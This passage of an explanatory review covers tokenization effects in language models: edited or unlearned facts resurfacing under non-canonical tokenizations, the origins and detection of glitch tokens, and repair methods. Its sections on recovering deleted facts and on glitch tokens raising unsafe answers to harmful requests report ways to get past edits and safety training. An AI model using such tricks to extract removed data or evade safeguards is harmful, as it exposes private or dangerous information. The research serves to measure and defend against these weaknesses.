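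There is very little evidence on whether edits work less well for names with more tokens. The closest result is from Yang and colleagues, who found that the difficult names were single tokens at the start of a prompt. *AnyEdit* (2025) reports success by the number of tokens in the new answer rather than in the name. MEMIT and AlphaEdit did much worse when that answer was longer than 30 tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* attributes many failed edits to multi-token entities, but in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It would be easy to test the question directly on existing data by grouping edits by the number of tokens in the subject's name and matching the groups for frequency.

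### Old answers under other tokenizations

In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of tokenization by changing the tokens of each prompt but not its text. They used five open models with 8 or 13 billion parameters (two Llama, two Tulu and one OLMo), six datasets, and six editing and unlearning methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They chose facts that each model knew before editing or unlearning. Afterward, they gave the model 30 random non-canonical tokenizations of each prompt and checked whether the old answer appeared in the output.

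On average, the models returned the old answer under 38.6 percent of the alternative tokenizations. The figure ranged from 19.7 to 58.9 percent across the 180 combinations of model, dataset and method, so no method came close to removing a fact under every tokenization. AlphaEdit generally did best. The unlearning method, Locate-then-Unlearn, did worst on two datasets of general knowledge and real authors, where four of the five models returned the old answer under about half or more of the alternative tokenizations.

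An unedited model also fails on some unusual tokenizations, so results after an edit are best compared with how often the same tokenizations worked before it. When Baser and colleagues tested MEMIT in Llama 3 on questions about real authors, 70.1 percent of the alternative tokenizations gave the old answer before the edit. Afterwards, 43.8 percent still did, 26.5 percent gave neither answer, and the remaining 30 percent or so gave the new one. So the edit eliminated only about three-eighths of the old answers. If other combinations are similar, 38.6 percent understates how often an edit fails on tokenizations that worked before it.

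However, the average may include some edits that never worked, because Baser and colleagues describe excluding failed edits only in a later experiment. This should matter little for MEMIT, which rarely fails on a single fact under the canonical tokenization, but it could matter more for the unlearning method.

The results fit the key-based account but don't establish it. Baser and colleagues re-split the whole prompt, so the words that specify the fact also had unfamiliar tokens, and they did not measure how far the key at the name had moved. They explicitly do not claim to have found the definitive mechanism. Researchers could test the key-based account by re-splitting only the name, calculating r for each tokenization, and checking whether the old answer returns when r falls below the edit's margin.

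The result depends on who controls the input. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can give it any sequence of token IDs. A hosted service that accepts only text and runs its own tokenizer doesn't allow this. Its users can still change some tokens by changing capitalization or spacing, but Baser and colleagues did not test such changes.

For open models the risk is practical, because someone looking for a deleted fact doesn't need to know the old answer in advance. Using only the released model, Baser and colleagues identified the original answer on the first guess for 60.9 percent of facts, and within five guesses for 74.5 percent. This may not matter much for a correction to an outdated fact, since most users will only use the canonical tokenization, but a single working tokenization is enough to expose a deleted phone number or dangerous instructions.

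### The cost of covering more tokenizations

A developer could repeat the edit for tokenizations where the model still gives the old answer. Baser and colleagues tried this with MEMIT on Llama 3, as well as ordinary fine-tuning, which can change all of the model's weights. They measured how much each method changed the probability of correct answers about closely related facts, which are called ripple effects.

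| Method | Alternative tokenizations returning the old answer | Ripple effect relative to MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 32% | 1.0 |
| Repeated MEMIT, 2 iterations | 14% | 3.3 |
| Repeated MEMIT, 3 iterations | 9% | 6.7 |
| Repeated MEMIT, 4 iterations | 4% | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 8% | 5.2 |

This may happen because, under the ROME formula, a related fact whose key overlaps with k\* also receives part of the correction. Each added tokenization adds another key, so the edit can disturb more related facts. Baser and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs of facts for their very similar internal states, so these ripple effects are probably larger than for typical facts. The table also gives only relative sizes, and an effect 5.2 times as large as a small one might be acceptable.

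Fine-tuning looks better than repeated editing at a similar level of coverage in Baser and colleagues' results, although they conclude that its side effects make it less suitable for targeted changes. Fine-tuning left 8 percent of the alternative tokenizations returning the old answer, with 5.2 times the ripple effect of MEMIT, while three iterations of MEMIT left 9 percent, with 6.7 times the ripple effect. The researchers tried only one fine-tuning setup, so a more careful one might do better.

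Yan and colleagues added a small network that moves the keys for different versions of a name toward the edited key. On rewordings not seen in training, this raised ROME's success rate from 62.6 to 75.5 percent and lowered locality by only 1.5 points. They did not test it on other tokenizations of the same text. It would also be a weak safeguard for deleted information in an open model, because a user could remove the added network.

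## Glitch tokens: where they come from and how they are found

A model can misread a familiar name when the tokenizer splits it in an unfamiliar way. It can also misread a string that is a single token if that token is under-trained, meaning it hardly ever appeared in the model's training text. An under-trained token's embedding may still be close to its random starting values, so it carries almost no information about the string. Many under-trained tokens are also glitch tokens, which a model often can't even repeat.

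### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found the best-known glitch tokens while studying something else, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They had sorted the token embeddings of GPT models into clusters and looked up the token nearest each cluster's center, expecting a word typical of the cluster. Instead they kept getting the same few odd strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". Many of these were among the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

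When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and stalled on most of the other strings. A version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions was more erratic. It said it couldn't hear, spelled out unrelated words, and answered a request to repeat "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." Some answers changed between runs even at temperature 0, which should always give the most probable continuation. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model produced.

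The wrong word also depended on the model. A contributor to the thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens* (2023) found that ChatGPT and one GPT-3.5 model reliably output "distribute", while an earlier GPT-3.5 model output "disperse". The contributor used such differences to work out which models were related.

OpenAI seems to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT by mid-February 2023, but similar tokens caused trouble in later models. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) reports that GPT-4 read that string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

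Both strings come from Reddit usernames. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* traced several of the odd tokens to a list of the most active members of r/counting, a forum where people count upward one post at a time. The member davidjl123 had posted there 163,477 times. The follow-up post *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces other tokens to the product pages of an online shop ("BuyableInstoreAndOnline"), to log files from games such as Minecraft and to the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. A Japanese token meaning "thirty-one" apparently comes from a promotion the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins ran in that game.

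### Different text for the tokenizer and the model

Developers can create under-trained tokens by building the tokenizer from one collection of text and training the model on another. In the case of the Reddit names, the tokenizer's sample probably contained so many r/counting comments that BPE gave " SolidGoldMagikarp" its own token. OpenAI then probably filtered the model's training text, and comments consisting of a single number were obvious candidates for removal. With few or no examples of the token, the model could not learn a useful embedding for it. When a user later typed the name, the tokenizer still produced the token, which the rest of the network had never learned to process.

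OpenAI has not released either collection, so this explanation is partly a guess. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* provides some support for it from a search for GPT-2's tokens in OpenWebText, a public recreation of the model's training data. Most known glitch tokens were rare there, and some, such as "EStreamFrame", didn't appear at all.

A token can also be frequent but appear in very few documents, because BPE counts occurrences and ignores how widely they are spread. One GPT-2 token consists of 64 garbled characters, "ÃÂ" repeated. It occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText, but a model learns very little from thousands of copies of the same garbled text. The occurrences are in only 26 of the 20,610 files and were traced to dozens of pages on a single website, archive.org.

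Rarity doesn't explain every case. The token ".[" appears in 20,604 of the files, yet Rumbelow and Watkins included it in their list. The catalog's author suggests that a model may also learn to mostly ignore a common token that doesn't help predict what comes next.

Reusing an old vocabulary can have the same effect as filtering. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse GPT-2's vocabulary but were trained on different text. They did not confirm this in GPT-2 itself.

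### Leftovers from merging

BPE can produce under-trained tokens even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text. It builds long tokens out of shorter ones and keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary, even if they no longer occur on their own. In the four-word example from the first section, "es" occurs only in "newest" and "widest", so once BPE has merged it into "est", it never appears as a token. The same happens to "lo" once "low" exists. A model trained on this corpus would therefore get no training on two of the four merged tokens.

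GPT-2's vocabulary contains " practition" for this reason, along with " practitioner" and " practitioners". *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* lists only 13 appearances of " practition" in OpenWebText, mostly in misspellings, rare forms such as "practitioning" and words broken across lines. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example from Qwen3.8. Its tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from pieces that include "rastructure", which few texts contain on its own and which is a glitch token in that model. The tokenizer still needs the merge, because without it "Infrastructure" breaks into three tokens.

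These leftovers can sometimes be spotted by their token numbers. GPT-2 numbers its merged tokens in the order BPE created them, and "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" are 40240, 40241 and 40242. When BPE extends a new token immediately, the shorter string probably occurred almost nowhere except inside the longer one. Looking for such consecutive numbers is a rough way to find suspicious tokens without running the model, but it misses some. For example, " SolidGoldMagikarp" comes more than 1,200 places after "GoldMagikarp".

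### Pieces of characters

In byte-level tokenizers, fragments of characters can also be under-trained tokens. When a character takes several bytes, BPE can make a token from only some of them. Such a token isn't readable text by itself and can appear only next to bytes that complete the character. If the vocabulary also has a token for the whole character, the fragment may almost never appear in training.

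Valid UTF-8 never uses 13 of the 256 possible bytes, but a byte-level vocabulary has a token for each of them. All 13 are among the 50 tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins found closest to the average embedding in GPT-J, at distances between 0.0626 and 0.0640. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is at 0.0628, about as close as the tokens for these unused bytes, which is strong evidence that GPT-J learned very little about it.

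### Detecting under-trained tokens from a model's weights

Land and Bartolo turned this kind of comparison into a general test that uses the model's output table. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final hidden state by that token's row in the table. Some models reuse the input embeddings as this table, and others have a separate one.

During training, a token's row in the input table receives a learning signal only when the token appears in the text. Every row in the output table receives one at every step, because the model also learns to give low scores to all the tokens that do not come next. A token that never comes next is always pushed toward a lower score, so the output rows of unused tokens end up pointing in nearly the same direction.

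To find that direction, Land and Bartolo average the output rows of n tokens that they know are unused, such as the impossible bytes or the spare rows that developers sometimes add to round up the size of a table:

m = (1/n) × Σ Uⱼ, for every known unused token j

They then measure how far each token's row points away from this average:

indicator for token i = 1 − (Uᵢ · m) ÷ (|Uᵢ| × |m|)

Uᵢ is the token's output row, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and |Uᵢ| is the row's length. The method first removes a component that nearly all rows share. If m is (3, 4), a token with the row (6, 8) points in the same direction, so its indicator is 0 and the token is suspicious. A token with the row (4, −3) has an indicator of 1. In models with a separate input table, the method can also use the length of the token's input row, which tends to be small when training rarely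 changed that row.

A low indicator doesn't prove that a token causes errors, so Land and Bartolo also test the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens by prompting the model to repeat them. They count a token as confirmed only if the model gives it a probability below 1 percent in every prompt. They typically confirm 0.1 to 1 percent of a vocabulary.

### Clusters, uncertainty and direct tests

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced GlitchHunter, a method based on the observation that glitch tokens tend to cluster together. It links tokens with similar embeddings, divides the resulting network into clusters, and tests the suspicious ones. GlitchHunter needed 73 percent fewer queries than testing every token, but it found only 63 percent of the glitch tokens on average, presumably because many of the ones it missed lie outside these clusters.

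GlitchMiner uses the model's uncertainty instead. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, ask the model to repeat a token t and calculate the entropy of its prediction:

H(t) = −Σ P(v) × log P(v), for every token v in the vocabulary

High entropy means that the model is unsure what to write next. To avoid running the model on the whole vocabulary, GlitchMiner takes the 32 tokens nearest to its starting point and estimates their entropy from the way entropy changes there:

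estimated H(t) = H(t₀) + gradient · (embedding of t − embedding of t₀)

Here t₀ is the starting token, and the gradient gives the direction in which entropy rises fastest. The program runs the model on the eight tokens with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest actual entropy. Wu and colleagues count a token as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in three differently worded prompts. Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens tested and 980 of the first 2,000 met this standard. Both figures are about 10 percent higher than those of the best earlier method.

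An entropy-based search may miss tokens that a model misreads with confidence. ChatGPT output "distribute" very reliably, so its entropy at that point may have been low. The search should more easily find tokens that cause erratic answers, like those from GPT-3.

GlitchQuiz tests tokens directly. Tang and colleagues, some of whom introduced the method in an earlier paper, used it in *GlitchPatch* to ask models to repeat every token in the vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. Testing every token takes far more computation than a targeted search, but it doesn't depend on a theory of what glitch tokens look like inside the model. Direct tests are also the only option for a closed model, since the other methods need access to its weights.

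### How common glitch tokens are

Estimates of the share of a vocabulary made up of glitch tokens range from less than 1 percent to almost 20 percent, largely because researchers count different things.

| Study | What counts as a glitch token | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Rumbelow and Watkins | GPT-3 and ChatGPT both have trouble repeating it | 0.7% |
| Land and Bartolo | Its probability is below 1 percent in every repetition prompt | usually 0.1–1% |
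| Li and colleagues | The model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length | 4.3% |
| Tang and colleagues | The model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length | 11.9–19.5% |

Rumbelow and Watkins's figure comes from 374 tokens, of which they called only 133 "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". Most of the second group were word fragments that ChatGPT completed when repeating them, such as "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics".

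In an appendix, Tang and colleagues count their glitch tokens again under narrower definitions. The percentages below come from those counts for four of their ten models.

| Model | Fails to repeat | Fails to repeat or spell | Fails any of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |

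Including spelling and length nearly doubles the totals and makes them depend more on the model's general ability. The two Llama models have the same vocabulary, but the smaller one fails on 22,026 tokens and the larger one on 15,878. When only repetition counts, the gap shrinks from 6,148 tokens to 1,684. Many of the smaller model's extra failures are therefore probably due to weaker spelling and counting rather than to tokens it never learned. Tang and colleagues argue that failures on the length task aren't just a general inability to count characters, because at least 80 to 88 percent of each vocabulary passes it. That is fair, but a model could still find some well-learned tokens harder to count than others.

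The spelling and length tests explain only part of the disagreement between Tang and colleagues and Land and Bartolo. Even with the repetition test alone, Tang and colleagues' figures are 6.8 to 9.6 percent, far above the usual 1 percent or less. Land and Bartolo's use of a shortlist isn't the main reason for the gap, because they confirmed only 191 tokens (0.4 percent) when they tested 49,575, nearly the whole vocabulary of an OLMo model.

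The standard for passing probably matters more. Tang and colleagues require the model to reproduce the token byte for byte. A model that turns "bsite" into "website" fails, even if it gave "bsite" a probability of 20 percent, which would be enough to pass Land and Bartolo's test. Tang and colleagues also include fragments of characters, which Land and Bartolo leave out of their prompt tests. The wording of the prompts may also matter. Li and colleagues also counted a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks, but they found a much smaller share of glitch tokens, perhaps because their prompts started the model's answer and sometimes included worked examples. They tested older models with other vocabularies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts.

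The lower figures are therefore better estimates of how many tokens a model has barely learned, while the higher ones are more useful for identifying strings a model might copy or spell incorrectly, whatever the reason.

### What a vocabulary shows about training data

Companies rarely publish their training data, but the vocabulary of an open-weight model is public. BPE adds a string to the vocabulary only if it was frequent in the text used to train the tokenizer, so a username or an advertising slogan in the vocabulary is good evidence about that text. It is weaker evidence about the model's own training data. " SolidGoldMagikarp", for example, became a glitch token because so little of the text containing it remained in that data. To learn about the model's training data, researchers have to check how well the model learned the token.

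Tang and colleagues cite Lennart Finke's 2025 post about OpenAI's open-weight model, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, as evidence that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5.

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, looks for traces of training data in the output tables of three models. Miyashita uses singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions along which the rows of a table vary. For each of the 30 strongest directions, Miyashita lists the 20 highest-scoring tokens and measures how similar their rows are, on a scale where 1 means that all the rows point the same way.

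In Google's Gemma 2, the most tightly grouped tokens, with a score of 0.88, come from English printed before the nineteenth century, such as "itſelf" with a long s. The tokenizer's sample must have included many old books for these spellings to have their own tokens. In Qwen2.5, the tightest groups consist of Korean characters. Other groups contain words that Miyashita considered too offensive to publish, and these groups appear in both the base and instruction-tuned models. Miyashita concludes that this material comes from the original training data and that later alignment training did not remove it.

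Miyashita attributes these traces to material that was common in the training data, whereas the Reddit names stand out because they were rare in it. But a tight group of similar rows doesn't show whether its tokens were common or rare in training. Land and Bartolo's method works because the output rows of unused tokens also point in nearly the same direction, so Qwen's Korean groups might consist of tokens that were rare in training. Calculating Land and Bartolo's indicator for those tokens would help to determine whether they were. The offensive groups show that Qwen's vocabulary contains offensive words, but not how often the model would use them.

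Miyashita also used the output table to look for glitch tokens in OpenAI's open-weight model and found a Chinese phrase meaning roughly "plant encyclopedia". Chinese and Japanese users had already reported this token. Finding one known example is encouraging but doesn't show how many others the method would miss.

### Strange output from ordinary tokens

A model can also behave strangely when every token in the prompt is normal. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Hruss (2026) reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 received a message containing only "see the below" and a dash, it wrote what looked like other people's messages, including private conversations and requests for advice. Hruss first suspected that the model was revealing other users' prompts, but came to think that it was filling in the text that seemed to be missing, as a base model would.

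The details support this explanation. When Hruss changed the message to "see the math proof below", the model wrote a proof, and when the message mentioned a story, the model wrote a story. When asked where the text came from, the model consistently said that the user had sent it. An under-trained token would be unlikely to produce output that matches the request this closely. The words in the message are also among the most common in English, so their tokens can't be under-trained.

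Tang and colleagues nevertheless cite the report as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models. The dash seems to matter, since some readers could reproduce the effect only after changing which dash they used. One reader suggested that the dash might act like a marker between separate training texts, which would give it a special role without making it under-trained. Others couldn't reproduce the effect on Claude's website, and one who failed more than 30 times there succeeded through Anthropic's developer interface.

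A simple way to check for a glitch token is to change the message's words and punctuation but leave it incomplete. If the model still invents the missing text, the cause is the incomplete prompt. If the strange replies stop when a single token changes but the meaning stays the same, that token is much more likely to be the cause.

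## What glitch tokens do to answers and how they are repaired

A model that can't repeat a token in an isolated test may still handle it in an ordinary request. Tang and colleagues checked this by drawing 2,000 glitch tokens at random from each of five models and using them in three more realistic tasks. The models had to answer a question about something whose name contains the token, copy a sentence that contains it, and complete a short piece of code that uses it as a function or variable name.

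On average, the models gave relevant answers to 43.7 percent of the questions, copied 39.5 percent of the sentences exactly and used the name correctly in 52.6 percent of the code. They failed at least one of the tasks for 70.7 percent of the tokens. They passed all the tasks for the other 29.3 percent, even though each of those tokens had failed a test of repetition, spelling or length.

Tang and colleagues did not run the same tasks with normal tokens, so these figures don't show how many failures the glitch tokens caused. Names that contain glitch tokens are often obscure, and a model might fail on them however the tokenizer split them. The best substitute for a control is the researchers' repair method, GlitchPatch, which gives the model different tokens for the same text. It raised accuracy to 69.3 percent on the questions, 65.7 percent on copying and 68.3 percent on code. The glitch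 tokens therefore account for at least 26 percentage points of the failures on questions and copying and 16 on code. The score for questions is lenient, though, because another language model judged only whether each answer was relevant to the thing named, not whether it was true.

One example is "fortawesome", a string that appears in the package names of a widely used icon library. When it is written with a space, as "fort awesome", the tokens are normal and the model describes the icon library. Without the space it is a single glitch token, and the model describes a game about building forts. After GlitchPatch replaces that token with normal ones that spell the same string, the model gives the relevant answer again. The model had evidently learned about the library but couldn't retrieve the information from the glitch token. The wrong answer does mention forts, so the token probably carries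 some information about the string.

Much larger models make similar mistakes. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters. The model repeated "Azalera" as "saysay" and said that "Kapunoang" has three letters. Asked to spell "ispiele", it wrote "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". The token "ispiele" is most of "Beispiele", the German word for "examples", so the model seems to have learned roughly what the token means but not how to spell it.

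A glitch token usually does little harm to the rest of a request. Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into sentences of 40 to 60 tokens and asked three models about other parts of the sentence. The models answered 89.4 percent of the questions correctly with the glitch token and 89.3 percent with GlitchPatch's replacement. In longer passages, the replacement reduced the models' loss on the 32 tokens after the glitch token by 3.8 percent on average. Replies can change more when the request is about the token itself. Li and colleagues found that older models' replies averaged 199 tokens for glitch tokens and 59 for normal ones.

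### Unsafe answers

Glitch tokens may also make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. Tang and colleagues gave three models 1,000 harmful requests each, with a randomly chosen glitch token in every request. On average, 23.4 percent of the answers were unsafe, with rates ranging from 17.3 percent for Llama 3.1 70B to 30.9 percent for Mistral 7B. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), reports a far higher average unsafe rate of 96.36 percent, which fell to 2.87 percent after the researchers repaired the tokens.

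The two studies probably differ so much because they measured different things. The 96 percent figure comes from work on methods for using glitch tokens to get past safety measures, so it is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve. The 23 percent figure is for tokens drawn at random, most of which nobody would choose for an attack. The studies also cover different sets of models. The later paper describes its result as a reproduction of the earlier findings, but it supports only the direction of the effect, not its size. After repair with GlitchEdit, 8.8 percent of answers were still unsafe in the later study, three times the rate in the earlier one, even though the later study started from a much lower rate.

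The later study gives no rate for the same requests without glitch tokens, and the earlier study's abstract compares only the rates before and after repair. Some models answer harmful requests fairly often even without glitch tokens, so the tokens may account for only part of each figure.

GlitchPatch lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 23.4 to 6.1 percent without changing the text of the requests, which is good evidence that the glitch tokens caused most of the unsafe answers in that study. Many of the remaining unsafe answers may come from tokens that GlitchPatch did not repair. It fails on about 13 percent of the three models' glitch tokens, and if requests with those tokens still got unsafe answers at the original rate, they would account for about half of the 6.1 percent.

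Tang and colleagues also report in the earlier paper that the effect also occurs in models with other tokenizers and in commercial moderation systems. Another tokenizer may split the same string into several well-learned tokens, so an under-trained embedding can't always explain the effect. The string's strangeness alone might confuse a safety system, or the rest of the request might be responsible. Testing equally strange strings made of normal tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

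### Repairs inside the model

The simplest repair would be to train the model to repeat its glitch tokens, but this can severely damage its other abilities. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on 3,000 examples of repetition. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 45.3 to 22.9 percent, about what it would get by guessing. The model also lost nearly all of its ability to write code.

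Zhang and colleagues' method, GlitchProber, changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, instead of its weights. They found that glitch tokens produce unusual activations and that the differences are largest in the later layers. GlitchProber runs a sample of normal tokens through the model to find which neurons in the later MLPs are active for more than 99 percent of them and which are active for none. When a glitch token appears, it raises the activations of neurons that should be active and scales down those of neurons that should be quiet. It doesn't change attention because that could disrupt the connections between tokens.

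This repaired an average of 50.1 percent of the glitch tokens in five models, meaning that the model could then repeat them. Making a token's activations look more typical doesn't add information about which token it is, so the method may help only if that information is still present in a weak or distorted form. The method can also reduce general ability. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Llama 2's MMLU score fell to 41.7 percent. Fan and colleagues found almost no loss on MMLU, but Yi-6B's score on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K fell from 40.7 to 11.2 percent.

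GlitchEdit, from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, changes a glitch token's embedding without training. In the version Tang and colleagues used for their later comparison, it mixes the embedding with those of up to ten nearby normal tokens, tries different proportions and keeps a mixture only if the model's behavior improves. The edited model runs at its normal speed. One drawback is that in models that use the same embedding table for input and output, the edit can also change how likely the model is to write the token.

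GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component, called an adapter, to the MLPs in later layers. Fan and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + gate × AB

The full formula includes a scaling factor, which equals 1 in their setup. In Llama 2, W has 4,096 × 11,008 entries, or about 45 million. A has four columns and B has four rows, so together they contain about 60,000 numbers. The gate is 1 if the input contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so the model is unchanged for all other inputs. But a single glitch token turns the adapter on for the whole request, including the normal text around it.

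Fan and colleagues report that GlitchCleaner repaired 86.9 percent of glitch tokens on average. They trained the adapter on the same tokens it was meant to repair, using the wording of the repetition test that had identified them. Part of that success may therefore come from memorized replies to that prompt.

### Replacing the token in the input

GlitchPatch works outside the model, replacing a glitch token with normal tokens that spell the same string. Zheng and colleagues had shown that models can understand many non-canonical tokenizations, and GlitchPatch relies on this ability.

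An obvious way to do this is to delete the BPE merge that creates the glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves its two parts separate. But other tokens may need the same merge. Without the one that creates "rastructure", for example, Qwen3.8 also fails the tests on "Infrastructure". Tang and colleagues deleted the last merge for every glitch token in two models:

| Model | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Glitch tokens in vocabulary |
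|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8% | 9.7% | 17.2% before, 18.9% after |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40.7% | 6.5% | 11.9% before, 12.7% after |

A vocabulary has many more normal tokens than glitch tokens, so a repair that fixes a large share of the glitch tokens but breaks a small share of the normal ones can break more tokens than it fixes. In the Llama model, the deletions fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300. Deleting earlier merges as well broke even more.

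GlitchPatch therefore keeps the merges unchanged. After the tokenizer processes the text, a separate program replaces only the numbers of known glitch tokens. "Infrastructure" keeps its own token, while "rastructure" by itself becomes a sequence of normal tokens. This guarantees that text without a listed glitch token reaches the model unchanged.

The difficult part is choosing the replacement, since most strings have several possible spellings in tokens and no single rule works best. Simply splitting each glitch token into the two parts it was merged from fixed only 38 to 44 percent of them in three models. Single characters or bytes did no better under GlitchPatch's limit of eight added tokens. GlitchPatch instead estimates which sequences are most promising, tests up to eight for each glitch token, and rejects any that fail a basic check of repetition, spelling or length. It scores the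 rest with a utility formula:

U = (tests fixed ÷ m) − κ × (tests broken ÷ m₊) − λ × (tokens added ÷ B)

Here m = 12 is the number of test prompts, and m₊ is the number the model passed with the original token. B = 8 is the maximum number of added tokens. The weight κ is 2, so breaking a test lowers U more than fixing one raises it, and λ is 0.02, so length has very little effect. The program accepts the best sequence only if U is above 0.05 and the model then passes four further tests.

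Suppose a model passes 4 of the 12 tests with the original token. One replacement fixes six of the failed tests but breaks one of the four that passed, and adds two tokens. Its utility is 6/12 − 2 × 1/4 − 0.02 × 2/8 = −0.005, so the program rejects it. Another replacement fixes only five tests but breaks none, and adds three tokens. Its utility is 5/12 − 0 − 0.02 × 3/8 ≈ 0.41, well above the threshold.

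### Comparing the four repairs

Tang and colleagues ran all four methods on the same glitch tokens. The fix rates in the table are averages over ten models. A token counts as fixed if it failed at least one of the repetition, spelling and length tests before the repair and passes all three afterward. Accuracy is averaged over the three realistic tasks in five models, and the figures for unsafe answers come from the harmful requests in three models.

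| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Accuracy in realistic tasks | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | 45.2% | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.6% | 46.8% | 21.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.4% | 51.9% | 8.8% |
| GlitchCleaner | Adapter in later layers | 70.7% | 57.9% | 15.6% |
| GlitchPatch | Tokens in the input | 85.1% | 67.8% | 6.1% |

The researchers who ran this comparison also developed GlitchPatch, and some of them developed GlitchEdit. The two methods from other teams did worse here than in their original papers, especially GlitchProber, which fixed half as many tokens. Different models or settings might explain this, but the stricter definition of a glitch token doesn't, because GlitchProber fixed only 22.9 percent even when Tang and colleagues counted repetition alone. GlitchPatch also chooses its replacements using the same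 three skills that determine the fix rate, although with different prompts. The realistic tasks are a fairer test, and GlitchPatch still leads by about 10 points on them.

GlitchEdit fixed fewer tokens than GlitchCleaner but prevented many more unsafe answers, so a higher fix rate doesn't always mean safer answers. A developer concerned about safety would need to measure safety directly instead of relying on tests of repetition and spelling.

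GlitchPatch can't repair a glitch token if no combination of normal tokens spells the same string. This is true of 1,473 of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens, or 5 percent, mostly single bytes and very short strings. GlitchPatch fixed 98.7 percent of tokens that had more than 50 such combinations. It also leaves a token unchanged if the model fails all 12 tests with it, because m₊ is then zero and the formula has no value. Only about 0.1 percent of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens are in this group, but they are probably among the worst. Because GlitchPatch changes only the input, it doesn't help when the model has trouble writing a glitch token in its reply.

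The table of replacements is also valid for only one version of a model. Developers must rebuild it after any change to the tokenizer or the weights, including fine-tuning. Building it took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight GPUs. That is little time for a company that releases a few models a year, but many people fine-tune open models themselves and may never run the tests.

### How often users meet glitch tokens

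By Tang and colleagues' broad definition, glitch tokens make up about 15 percent of the ten vocabularies, but they are much rarer in actual text. The researchers found at least one glitch token in 1.9 percent of the items in four standard benchmarks. The share was 0.6 percent for the arithmetic problems in GSM8K and 7.6 percent for the programming tasks in HumanEval, where unusual names are common.

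Most of these tokens made no difference to the result. GlitchPatch replaced a token in 489 of about 31,600 cases, counting each item once per model. Five wrong answers became right and two right answers became wrong, so accuracy on those cases rose only from 66.1 to 66.7 percent. By this measure, glitch tokens account for almost none of the errors current models make on ordinary exam questions.

Newer models may also have fewer glitch tokens. Fan and colleagues, using only the repetition test, counted 2,539 in version 0.1 of Mistral 7B and 1,020 in version 0.3. They attribute the decline to larger and more varied training data, a plausible but untested explanation.

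Benchmarks probably understate how often users encounter glitch tokens, because their questions are short and cleanly written. If glitch tokens were equally common in longer text, a document 100 times the length of a typical benchmark question would contain at least one about 85 percent of the time. Log files, product databases and computer code are also more likely than exam questions to contain the odd strings that become glitch tokens. Most of these tokens would still be harmless, since a model can summarize a long log without reproducing every string in it.

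The risk is greatest when a task depends on the exact string. A company whose product name or database field is a glitch token could see the same error in every request, even if other users never do. If a model changes an identifier while copying it, a program can fail or retrieve the wrong record. For most users, though, glitch tokens are a minor source of factual errors, and rare names and failures of recall matter far more. The rarity of glitch tokens is less reassuring for safety, because an attacker can choose which token to use.

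## Numbers, dates and spelling

Most people rarely encounter glitch tokens, but they give models numbers, dates and spelling questions all the time. The answers often depend on single characters, which even well-learned tokens can hide or group badly.

### Four ways to cut a number

Ordinary BPE treats digits like letters, so it creates tokens for whichever strings of digits were common in its sample text. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found no clear pattern to which three-digit numbers have their own token in GPT-3's vocabulary. For example, 710 may have one while 711 doesn't. Two four-digit numbers can therefore split in different places, and the model has to learn which number each combination of pieces represents.

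Most newer tokenizers follow a fixed rule instead.

| Rule | 8492079913 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Learned chunks | no fixed pattern | GPT-3, Claude 2.1, the first OLMo |
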